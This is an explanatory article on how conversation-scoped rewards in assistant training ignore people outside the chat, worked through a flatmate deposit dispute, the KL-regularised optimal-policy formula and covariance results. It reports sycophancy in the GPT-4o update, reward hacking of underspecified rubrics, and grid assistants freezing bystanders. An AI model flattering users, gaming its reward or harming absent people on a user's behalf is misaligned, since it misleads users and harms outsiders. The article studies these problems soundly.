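# Conversation-scoped reward and the interests of people outside the chat

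## What is conversation-scoped reward, and who is left out of it?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a language model, a program that continues text, and its developer then trains it further to answer requests usefully. In part of this training, the model writes an answer, a person or another program scores it, and the training procedure makes similar answers more likely if the score is high. The score is called a reward, and the stretch of interaction that receives one reward is called an episode, which is usually one answer, one conversation or one task. A conversation-scoped reward depends only on what the episode contains, so it leaves out later consequences and reports from people who took no part.

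Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat and disagree about a deposit. Ana describes the quarrel to an assistant and asks it to write to Ben. She likes the letter, presses the thumbs-up button and sends it. Her click may end up in the company's training data. Ben reads the letter and may find that it misstates what he agreed to, but he never sees the rating form. He is a third party, or outsider, meaning someone affected by an answer who is neither the user nor the developer or business that offers the assistant. *TrustMI* (2026), a paper on how assistants trust their users, labels such requests "third-party stakes" because the consequences affect a specific other person and the assistant has only the user's account to go on. Its examples include a complaint to a landlord about a neighbour and advice on what to say to a relative who has borrowed money.

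### How an answer gets its score

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, across a large collection of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 puts the collection at more than 10 trillion tokens. Nobody scores answers at this stage, and people use judgement only in choosing the text.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Whoever writes an example letter to a flatmate decides what a good one looks like.

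Reward training needs a source of scores, and the classic source is preference data: records of which of two or more answers a rater or user preferred. The best-known early recipe is that of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each request, over some 33,000 requests. With these rankings the team trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how a rater would judge an answer. It takes in the request x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two answers matches, as nearly as possible, the odds that a rater prefers one to the other:

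P(rater prefers A to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to prefer either. If one scores a point higher, the rater prefers it about 73 per cent of the time. The reward model's only inputs are the request and the answer, so Ben's reaction to the letter can affect the score only if a rater guesses at it from the text.

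In the reinforcement learning stage the model receives a request, writes an answer and gets its score, and at that point, in the words of Ouyang and colleagues, the procedure "ends the episode". The team also subtracted a penalty for drift, so that the quantity the model learns to raise is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The reference model is the model as it stood before reward training, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty bears on outsiders as well. A habit that the model already had, whether good or bad for Ben, tends to survive reward training unless the reward pushes against it.

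Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. The developer trains the assistant directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with the reference model again as the baseline. The judgement about which answer is better still comes from whoever produced the pairs.

### Who does the judging

In Ana's case, the judge is a live user. OpenAI similarly used feedback from live users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

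A paid rater stands in for the user who wrote the request. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer that user's intent, and warned that the contractors could guess wrong because they had only the text. The researchers also had to decide what raters should do when a user asked for something potentially harmful. During training, they had raters put helpfulness to the user first, because the alternative required design decisions that they left to later work. In the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

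Developers now use other models for part of the judging. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual method for open-ended tasks, in which a rubric breaks quality down into explicit criteria, an AI judge checks the answer against each one, and the procedure combines the results into a single number. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, as signs that such rewards matter in large-scale training. The judge's instructions determine whose standpoint it takes. In an experiment in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the judge reads a conversation and rates the latest answer from 1 to 10 "from the perspective of the user", so it would represent Ana's standpoint but not Ben's.

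A developer could add a line to the rubric about fairness to people the letter mentions, such as Ben. Without that line, better judging may not help him much. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested medical and scientific tasks and found that stronger checking did not stop models from exploiting a rubric that left important failures unspecified. Judges who followed the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the model as it was before that training. Applying this result to Ben is an inference, since the tasks did not involve quarrels between flatmates, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject.

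In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often replace opinion by confirming that the answer matches a known solution or that the code passes its tests, but no such check exists for a letter about a deposit.

Commercial assistants learn from a mix of these. OpenAI's listed considerations include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour) and liked by users, and it says their relative weights shape the result. The considerations about safety and rules allow outsiders' interests to count, but only indirectly, because someone else has to think of Ben. The newer methods have not replaced the old one. Anthropic still lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training text for Claude Opus 5.

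### Later effects and absent people

A conversation-scoped reward leaves out two things that are easy to confuse. It doesn't score anything that happens after the episode, including what happens to Ana. It also doesn't score effects on people outside the conversation, such as Ben, even when those effects are immediate. Ana's case can go wrong in both ways.

| | Effect on Ana, the user | Effect on Ben, the outsider |
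|---|---|---|
| During the conversation | She reads a letter she likes | The assistant infers from Ben's messages that he is in debt, and tells Ana |
| After the conversation | Ben digs in, and she never recovers her money | Ben pays for damage he did not cause |

Ana's rating directly measures only the top left cell. The top right cell shows that the omissions are separate, because the harm to Ben there is complete before Ana rates anything.

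The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-documented case of a reward that left out later effects. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That is an improvement for Ana, since a company that asked her a month later might learn that the letter had backfired, but the company would still be asking only Ana. If Ben also rated the letter when he read it, the score would cover one more person but still nothing that happened the next day.

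*TrustMI* makes a similar distinction when it sorts requests by who bears the risk. Its categories include "third-party stakes" and "self-directed risk", where the user bears the risk, as when someone asks for a letter resigning without notice tomorrow. A reward that followed users for longer would catch many bad outcomes of the resignation letter but few of the bad outcomes for a neighbour. The cut-off in time by itself misses later harm to both users and outsiders, so if assistants turn out to favour users, something else must be the cause.

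One detail of the InstructGPT work involves both omissions. Early on, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the label because it took too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. They replaced it with features that a rater can identify from the text alone, such as sexual or violent content, or language that denigrates a protected class. This was reasonable given what the raters could know, but a courteous letter that misstates what Ben agreed to has none of those features.

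### Direct and social alignment

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit to someone who had no part in the exchange that caused it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use this idea to divide AI alignment, roughly the problem of giving AI systems the goals people want them to have, into direct and social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects others. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

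In their examples, the kind of alignment failure depends on what the operator wants. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If the result dismays Mark, he specified his goal too narrowly and direct alignment has failed. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the system is doing what he asked, and social alignment has failed. The effects on the public can be the same in both cases. Direct alignment takes other people into account only to the extent that the operator is altruistic. Similarly, Ana's thumbs-up reflects Ben's interests only as far as she knows and cares about them.

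Ana's case does not fit exactly, because by "operator" Korinek and Balwit mean whoever creates, operates and controls the system, which for a commercial chatbot is largely the company. A company may have its own reasons to care about Ben when Ana does not, such as the law or its reputation. Training on Ana's ratings alone could therefore fail the company as well as society.

Social alignment also allows an answer to leave some people worse off. Korinek and Balwit ask that the balance of benefits and harms be the one society would choose, and they concede that society often has no settled choice. They argue that, in practice, a socially aligned system respects the rankings on which people generally agree and has latitude elsewhere. Most people would agree that the letter should not invent a promise by Ben. There is much less agreement about how hard Ana may press her claim, so a reward that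 ignored Ben on that question would not violate any agreed standard.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reaches a compatible view from the economics of delegation. He distinguishes failures over whose goals a system serves from failures caused by a badly specified objective or by poor information about what the system is doing. A system can be accurate and transparent and still serve one group at the expense of another. Ben's complaint is about whose goals the system serves, while better reward models and judges mostly address the other two problems.

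### Assistants built around one user

Developers have organised several parts of an assistant, including the reward, around a single person. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, call this the single-user assumption, meaning that information and authority centre on a primary user. They find it in the standard chat format, which has one "user" role for human input; in instruction training, which optimises the reply to that user; and in preference training, which commonly reduces feedback to one overall objective without representing several people who want different things.

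Their review covers 58 studies of what happens when non-users become involved. They define a non-user as someone who does not operate the assistant but becomes involved through information about them, sensing in a shared space, or exposure to the assistant's outputs or actions. Ben fits this definition in two ways, because Ana's account describes him and he then receives the letter.

Chen and colleagues extracted 118 distinct risks from the 58 studies. These risks involved 123 roles for additional people, of which 100 were direct, as when several people shared an assistant or an assistant dealt with a colleague on its user's behalf. Only 23 roles were indirect. Fifteen of those concerned people near a microphone or camera or otherwise exposed to what an assistant did, and the other 8 concerned people involved through information in somebody else's messages and files. These figures count what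 researchers have written about, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm in real use. Thirty of the 58 studies were preprints, and 24 of the 118 risks rested on argument without data from the study itself.

The review groups the risks into confusion over who is speaking, leaks of information between people, failures of group coordination, unclear authority, and social disruption. None of these categories is specifically for an assistant that takes its user's side in a dispute with an absent person. The discussion of authority raises nearly the opposite worry, that a counterparty may pressure a negotiating assistant into concessions against the person it represents. One of the tested remedies is a "principal-loyalty scaffold" that holds the assistant to its user's instructions. The review is good evidence that designers build around one user, but it contains little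 about whether the resulting answers shortchange everyone else.

### Partiality and its neighbours

Partiality means giving the user's interests or side more weight than an outsider's equal claim because they are the user's. So a letter that takes Ana's side is not partial if she is right about the deposit. An assistant that would write an equally slanted letter for Ben, had he asked first, is still partial, but towards users in general rather than Ana in particular.

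Whether partiality is a fault depends on the degree and the task. People who ask for help with a letter expect some advocacy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among the AI system, the user, the developer and society. It lists favouring the user at society's expense as one way alignment can fail, and favouring society at the user's expense as another. So an assistant that lectured Ana on Ben's point of view and never wrote the letter could fail too.

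Sycophancy differs from partiality, though the two often occur together. It is the tendency to please or agree with the user beyond what the facts support. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update includes flattery, but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Much of this involves no third party. A model that praises a bad poem may wrong the poet, but it wrongs nobody else. Partiality can also occur without flattery. An assistant might tell Ana that her draft is whining and badly argued, and then write one that beats Ben more effectively. Rewarding candour would not prevent this. The AI judge in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, for instance, can play a user who dislikes sycophantic answers and wants balance even against their own ideology. Such a judge penalises flattery but still scores answers from the user's point of view.

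Helping a user need not harm anyone else. If Ana wants a recipe converted to metric units, nobody else has a competing interest, and even the deposit letter could list the receipts and propose a split that suits both flatmates. Harm can arise when an assistant passes over an option like that. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations in which an assistant helped its user in ways that reduced a bystander's control over their surroundings, although reversible or mutually beneficial actions were available. The simulations don't measure how often chatbots do this, but they show that an assistant can harm a bystander even when its only objective is to help its user.

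"Loyalty" has several meanings when applied to an assistant that sides with its user. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), it is one of the duties that a developer may owe to users who have come to rely on its system. In the negotiation studies, it is a set of instructions. Learned loyalty is the claim that training has left the model with an internal disposition to advance the user's interests, one that would persist where doing so earned no reward. The rival, structural explanation, which fits a slanted letter to Ben equally well, is that partiality follows from what the reward measures and omits, whatever the model's inner aims.

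## What does such a reward teach a model about people who are absent?

For the most common training objective, we can calculate exactly how much of an assistant's partiality the reward could produce by itself, provided that training finds the best possible solution. In this calculation, a policy is a model described by how likely it is to give each possible answer to each request.

### The trained policy as a reweighted reference policy

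Averaged over all the answers that the model might give to a request x, the InstructGPT objective, reward minus drift penalty, is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. Training looks for the probabilities π(y | x) that make J as large as possible while still adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to the probability of a single answer, and set the result to zero:

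r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − β + λ = 0

Neither β nor λ depends on the answer, so the reward minus the drift penalty must come out the same for every answer. If it did not, moving a little probability from an answer with a lower net value to one with a higher net value would increase J. Solving for π gives the central result:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π* is the best policy. As before, π_ref is the reference model, r is the score and β is the weight of the drift penalty, so a small β allows large changes from the reference model. The function exp is the exponential, so equal increases in reward multiply an answer's probability by equal factors. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all answers y, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

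Z(x) cancels when one compares two answers, A and B:

π*(A | x) / π*(B | x) = [ π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x) ] × exp( ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) / β )

Reward training therefore multiplies the model's existing odds of A over B by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward. If A scores exactly β higher than B, the odds in its favour grow about 2.7 times. If the scores are equal, the odds don't change. An absent person's interests can affect the result only through the reference model's habits or through the score.

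The result also covers direct preference optimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, relies on this correspondence between policies and rewards. Here r is the reward that the recorded preferences imply.

### Three letters about a deposit

Suppose Ana's assistant could write any of three letters to Ben. The fair letter lists the receipts and proposes a split. The one-sided letter leaves out a repair that Ben paid for, which pleases Ana more and leaves Ben 1 unit worse off. The indiscreet letter proposes the same split as the fair one but copies in the landlord and mentions Ben's debts, which also leaves Ben 1 unit worse off and gains Ana nothing. The reward is Ana's satisfaction alone, with β = 0.1, and the numbers are invented for illustration.

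| Letter | Ana's satisfaction | Loss to Ben | Probability before reward training | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| One-sided | 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Indiscreet | 0.6 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The last column is calculated by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r/β), which is about 403 for the fair and indiscreet letters and about 2,981 for the one-sided letter. The products are roughly 242, 596 and 81. Dividing each by their sum, 919, gives the new probabilities.

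Ana's average satisfaction rises from 0.64 to 0.73, and Ben's average loss rises from 0.40 to 0.74. Both increases come entirely from the one-sided letter. Its score is 0.2 higher than the fair letter's, so its odds relative to the fair letter grow by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4.

The odds between the fair and indiscreet letters stay at three to one. The indiscreet letter becomes rarer only because the one-sided letter takes probability from the other two in proportion. The reward neither discourages nor encourages exposing Ben's debts. On this evidence, such a reward teaches the model indifference to Ben, and he loses where his interest competes with Ana's satisfaction. He can also gain by luck, without anyone having thought of him. If Ana found the indiscreet letter embarrassing and rated it 0.5, the odds in favor of the fair letter over the indiscreet one would rise from three to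 one to about eight to one.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a bleaker theorem about an agent that maximises a measure covering only some of the things people care about. If the measure always rises with the things it covers, and the optimisation converges, each thing left out ends at its minimum. Ben's interests do not fall that far in the deposit case, for two reasons. First, the paper assumes the agent can move resources from what the measure omits to what it includes, so every omitted good competes with the reward, but Ben's privacy does not compete with Ana's satisfaction. Second, the drift penalty keeps some chance that the model writes the fair letter. Without the penalty, and with enough training, the model would write only the one-sided letter.

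### Where real training departs from the formula

Developers choose β, and the outcome for Ben depends heavily on it. The one-sided letter would reach only 0.23 at β = 1, but 0.93 at β = 0.05. Repeating the training has a similar effect to lowering β. Some developers reset the reference model to the latest version and train again, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same ideal solution as a single round with β divided by k. Two rounds at β = 0.1 would therefore also take the one-sided letter to 0.93. In that paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar scores from the reward model, but resetting did significantly better on the true objective, so the formula doesn't capture all the effects of resetting.

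The unchanged odds between the fair and indiscreet letters also depend on the penalty. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising the average reward pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and the penalty only opposes this push. With no penalty, a model choosing between two equally rewarded letters could settle on either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a similar problem when β is small but not zero, because a real network can learn to repeat one acceptable answer much more easily than it can learn the exact probabilities in the formula. For Ben, this means chance could decide whether the model ends up always discreet or always indiscreet, and the reward would not correct it in either case.

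The formula also differs from a language model in that it solves for each request separately, as if the developer could adjust the letter about the deposit without changing anything else. A network uses the same parameters for all its answers. If one-sided and indiscreet letters have features in common, such as little attention to Ben's position, rewarding one might make the other more common, in this dispute or in an unrelated one. The formula neither predicts this nor rules it out, because it describes only what is rewarded. How a network generalises from that is an empirical question.

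### Counting Ben's loss in the score

Suppose the rater, because of an instruction or out of ordinary decency, subtracts w times Ben's loss from the score. The fair letter still scores 0.6, the one-sided letter scores 0.8 − w, and the indiscreet letter scores 0.6 − w. At w = 0.2, the fair and one-sided letters tie at 0.6 and the indiscreet letter drops to 0.4. Training then gives the three letters probabilities of about 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03, in that order.

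A rater who gave Ben's loss only a fifth of the weight of Ana's satisfaction would therefore remove the one-sided letter's advantage. This break-even weight is Ana's gain divided by Ben's loss, here 0.2 divided by 1, so it is small when the outsider loses much more than the user gains. If Ben lost only 0.2 from the omission of the repair, the rater would have to count his loss in full. At the break-even weight, the reward no longer favours the one-sided letter, but the odds between it and the fair letter only return to three to one, as in the reference model. A developer who wanted the one-sided letter to become rare would need a larger w. At w = 1, the fair letter would have a probability above 99.9 per cent.

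The arithmetic assumes a common scale for Ana's satisfaction and Ben's money, which real ratings don't provide. It does show that a little concern for Ben in the score can have a large effect, which both supports and weakens the structural explanation. A reward that omits Ben is enough to produce strong partiality in this example, but so is one that gives him a weight of 0.05 or 0.1, and an observer who saw only the letters could not easily tell which reward produced them.

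In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) studies what happens when a model is trained with one set of weights on the criteria for a good answer, but a different set matters in use. His criteria are qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, but the argument also applies if one criterion is Ana's satisfaction and another is Ben's loss. As β shrinks, the trained model puts nearly all its probability on the answer that is best under the training weights. If a different answer is best under the weights that matter, further training on the same reward cannot remove the shortfall. If Ana and Ben count equally, the fair letter is worth 0.6 and the one-sided letter −0.2. The average over the three letters is 0.24 before reward training and about −0.01 after it at β = 0.1, and it approaches −0.2 as β falls towards zero.

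Gans compares this with a design that leaves the model less specialised, generates several candidates and then chooses among them with the right weights. In quarrels like this one, the result depends heavily on who chooses. If the assistant showed Ana all three letters, she would pick the one-sided letter more reliably than the trained model does.

### Ben's own chat does not restore the balance

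One might hope that this evens out, because Ben has an assistant too. A developer averages rewards over millions of conversations, and people who are outsiders in one are users in another. An assistant that must satisfy all of them might therefore have to treat them all fairly.

A second invented example shows why it need not be. Ana and Ben each ask the same assistant, in separate chats, who is right about the deposit. If it tells both "you are right", each rates the answer 0.9. If it gives both balanced advice, each rates it 0.6. But if both are told they are right, they go on quarrelling, and the longer quarrel later leaves each of them 0.5 worse off.

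| Advice given to both | Total score in training | Later cost to the two of them | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are right" | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Balanced | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The average reward includes both people and is still higher for the worse policy. At β = 0.1, the difference of 0.3 in each chat multiplies the odds of flattery by about 20. If the reference model flattered one person in five, the trained model would flatter five in six.

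Averaging fails here because each score records one person's reaction to one answer. If Ben opens his own chat to complain about Ana's letter, his rating will apply to the assistant's reply to him and will not lower the score of the answer that encouraged Ana. Averaging does ensure that the assistant treats Ana and Ben alike as users, which has some value, but it does not help a landlord or a neighbour who receives such letters and never uses an assistant.

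Whether later ratings would help depends on whose stubbornness causes the loss of 0.5. If Ana's own stubbornness causes her loss, a survey a month later would reflect it, because she would rate flattery at 0.4 and balanced advice at 0.6. But suppose each person's stubbornness causes the other to lose 0.5. Then flattery leaves Ana 0.3 better off, even in hindsight, whatever Ben's assistant told him. If Ben received balanced advice, she gets 0.9 with flattery and 0.6 without it, and if he received flattery, she gets 0.4 with it and 0.1 without it. The same holds for Ben, so a reward based on each user's own long-term satisfaction would still lead to flattery for both, leaving each with 0.4 when both could have had 0.6. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Only a score that linked the two chats and counted each answer's effect on both people would favour balanced advice.

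*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues for studying assistants in groups because competent agents that act rationally for the people they represent can produce poor results for everyone. *Position* (2026), which makes the case for optimising language models for well-being, argues that commercial training can produce a system that is close to ideal for each person's immediate satisfaction but still increases polarisation or erodes what people agree on. The paper does not measure this effect, and its size would depend on how often people on both sides of a dispute consult an assistant and act on what they hear.

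### When training amplifies agreement

In both examples the direction of the change depends on which answers happen to please. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn this into a general condition for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of reward training that uses human preferences. Let g(x, y) be any bounded measure of an answer, for instance 1 if the answer endorses a false belief that the user has expressed and 0 if it does not. From the formula for π* they derive

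average of g after training − average of g before = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

where Cov is the covariance across the answers that the reference model would give. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Reward training therefore makes agreement more common exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, the agreeing ones tend to have a high value of exp(r/β).

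For a yes-or-no feature, the right-hand side becomes p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x), where p is the share of the reference model's answers that have the feature, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among answers with and without it. Shapira and colleagues study agreement, but the identity holds for any bounded measure, so g can also mark the letters that cause Ben a loss. In the deposit case, p is 0.4. Dividing m₁, m₀ and Z by exp(6) to keep the numbers small gives 4.19, 1 and 2.28. The change is then 0.34, which matches the rise in Ben's average loss from 0.40 to 0.74.

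Training is indifferent to outsiders when the covariance is zero, increases harm to them when it is positive, and reduces harm when it is negative. If users dislike nasty letters, the covariance would be negative, and training on their satisfaction would protect people like Ben. The effect also depends on the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero if the reference model almost never writes letters that harm Ben. A moderate reward for such letters would then do little to make them more common.

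When β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and the condition for agreement to grow reduces to whether agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. When β is smaller, rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while one correcting answer in ten earns 3 and the rest earn 0. Agreeing answers have the higher mean, and at β = 2 training makes agreement more common. At β = 0.5, the few high-reward corrections have more influence, and agreement becomes rarer. So if an assistant occasionally wrote a fair letter that Ana loved, training it harder on her satisfaction could help Ben.

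Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. If the reward model fits the preferences exactly, the difference in mean reward equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreement in those comparisons. This average can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons, because a few answers that raters find intolerable can outweigh many mild preferences. For example, nine in ten agreeing answers might each beat a correction 70 per cent of the time, while one in ten is so bad that it wins once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement would then win 63 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds would be slightly negative, so the reward would favour correction.

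The bias Shapira and colleagues describe is towards whatever the person asking believes, so it can favour either side of an argument, depending on who asks. A reward model can learn to favour agreement even from data that cover both sides equally, so collecting preferences from both Ana's and Ben's camps would not be enough to prevent the bias. The researchers also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request rates the answer, because people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Ana rates an answer to her own request when she gives it a thumbs-up.

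The researchers tested the main mechanism on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and correcting responses did on most of them. The researchers then let a model draft several answers and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of drafts grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The questions had known answers and involved no third party. A rater has much less to check in a quarrel over a deposit, which might make the bias larger, but this experiment cannot show whether it does.

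The same mathematics gives the smallest correction that stops the growth, a penalty of β log(m₁/m₀) on every answer with the unwanted feature. For letters that cause Ben a loss of 1 unit, the penalty is about 0.14, slightly less than the w of 0.2 that removes the one-sided letter's advantage, and it holds his average loss at 0.40. Applying the penalty requires a detector that recognises the feature during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that a detector of agreement would be noisy and that a model could learn to exploit its errors. Harm to Ben would be harder to detect than agreement, because the detector would have only Ana's account to work from.

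### Bystanders in a grid

The calculations so far take Ben's losses as given. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Yang, Zhang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, uses simulations to measure a bystander's losses in terms of empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions influence where it ends up. Formally, it is the mutual information between the agent's next few actions and its later state. A person who can walk in four directions has some empowerment, and loses all of it if every direction is blocked.

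The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's empowerment, added up over time, is lower with the trained assistant than with some reference assistant. The central theorem concerns trade-off actions, each of which raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, counting later effects. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, summed over the situations it meets, with later ones counting for less. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from every other difference between the two assistants. Then the trained assistant disempowers the bystander whenever

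η δ_B > ε

For example, if η is 2 and the bystander loses 0.3 from each action, these actions cause a total loss of 0.6, and the bystander ends up worse off unless other changes fully offset it.

The theorem is correct but modest. It assumes that the assistant takes harmful actions more often and that the compensating benefits are limited, and the conclusion follows by subtraction. It does not show that training for one user makes η large. It is useful because it locates the problem in what the assistant tends to do, since a world may offer many opportunities to harm a bystander that a given assistant never takes.

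To test whether training does produce the harm, Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal, and a new goal appears when they reach it. They trained the assistant by reinforcement learning either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach the current goal. Neither objective included the bystander. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that moved at random.

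| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to help the user reach a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The lowest and highest rates, 27 and 96 per cent, come from assistants with the same set of abilities. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant trained on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. On their account, an assistant trained on empowerment has less reason to freeze anyone, because the empowerment calculation assumes that other people move at random and so already allows for the bystander. Two objectives that both serve only the user can therefore lead to very different treatment of other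 people. This fits the covariance result, that the effect on an omitted person depends on which harms happen to increase the reward.

The grid also contains a case similar to the indiscreet letter. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. Moving the box would free the bystander, but the user's goal never appears in that corner, so the assistant leaves the box where it is. Freeing the bystander wouldn't conflict with the user's interests, but the assistant earns no reward for it.

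The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment because its training objective counted only benefits to the user, not because it was short-sighted. The objective added up those benefits over episodes of 50 steps, with only slight discounting, so the assistant got credit for effects that arrived later. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, it raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights were an arbitrary choice, and finding better ones is the same problem as choosing w.

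The percentages also reflect the design of the grid. The program that generated the layouts was written to place the user where boxes could trap them, and it fitted everyone into 25 squares, where almost any help gets in somebody's way. The percentages depend too on the comparison with an assistant that moves boxes at random. The random assistant will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, and an assistant that leaves the same bystander trapped counts as disempowering them.

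The gap between the grid and a language model is even larger. Nobody in the grid talks, so an assistant there cannot mislead anyone, flatter the user or misreport what the bystander agreed to. The bystander only walks towards a goal and never adapts or complains, whereas Ben can write back. Chen and colleagues found reports of people in shared accounts adapting by deleting their histories or moving to private accounts because others might read them. The training also differs, because the grid objective was computed from the simulation, while a chatbot's reward comes largely from judgements about text, and a judge may take Ben's interests into account.

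The most important difference between the grid assistants and a language model may be where they start. The grid assistants learned everything they did from the objective. A language model begins reward training with habits from pretraining and SFT, including courtesy and fairness towards absent people. The formula for π* represents these habits as π_ref. The grid experiments are evidence about what a reward for one person does when there is no such prior conduct to preserve. They don't show how much of this conduct a language model has or how much survives reward training.

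## How do outsiders' interests reach training, and which are lost?

An absent person can influence the trained model only through the reference model's behavior or through the score. Ben contributes to neither, so his interests reach training only if someone else considers them. That might be the people whose writing the model learned from, Ana, a paid rater, the staff who write the raters' instructions and the company's published rules, or, much later, a journalist or a regulator. They don't all notice the same people or harms.

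### What a model picks up from text

People wrote about fairness to absent people long before anyone trained an assistant. Advice columns, court judgments and forum threads where strangers tell a poster that the flatmate had a point all record what people consider underhanded in a quarrel over money. A model that learns to predict such text also learns these standards, which affect how likely it is to write one letter rather than another. In the deposit example, they partly explain why the fair letter could start with a probability of 0.60.

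However, how often people write something is a poor guide to whether they approve of it. The same collection contains demand letters, sales copy and furious reviews, and people writing on their own behalf seldom present the other side's case. Pretraining therefore teaches a model both how to be fair to Ben and how to beat him, and later training largely determines which it does. SFT narrows the choice, because somebody picks the example letters. But OpenAI takes some of its examples from existing models, so an older model's way of treating outsiders, good or bad, can pass into a new one without anyone reviewing it.

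A habit learned from text, such as discretion about Ben's debts, can survive reward training as long as dropping it doesn't earn a higher reward.

### What Ana passes on

Ana may care about Ben. They share a kitchen, and she will have to face him after he reads the letter. If she dislikes a draft because it would humiliate him, she can press thumbs-down, which adds a little of Ben's interest to the data. But the click doesn't record her reason. To OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and Ana's would look the same if she had found the letter too long. With enough clicks, training can still pick up what the disliked letters have in common, so her concern is diluted but not lost.

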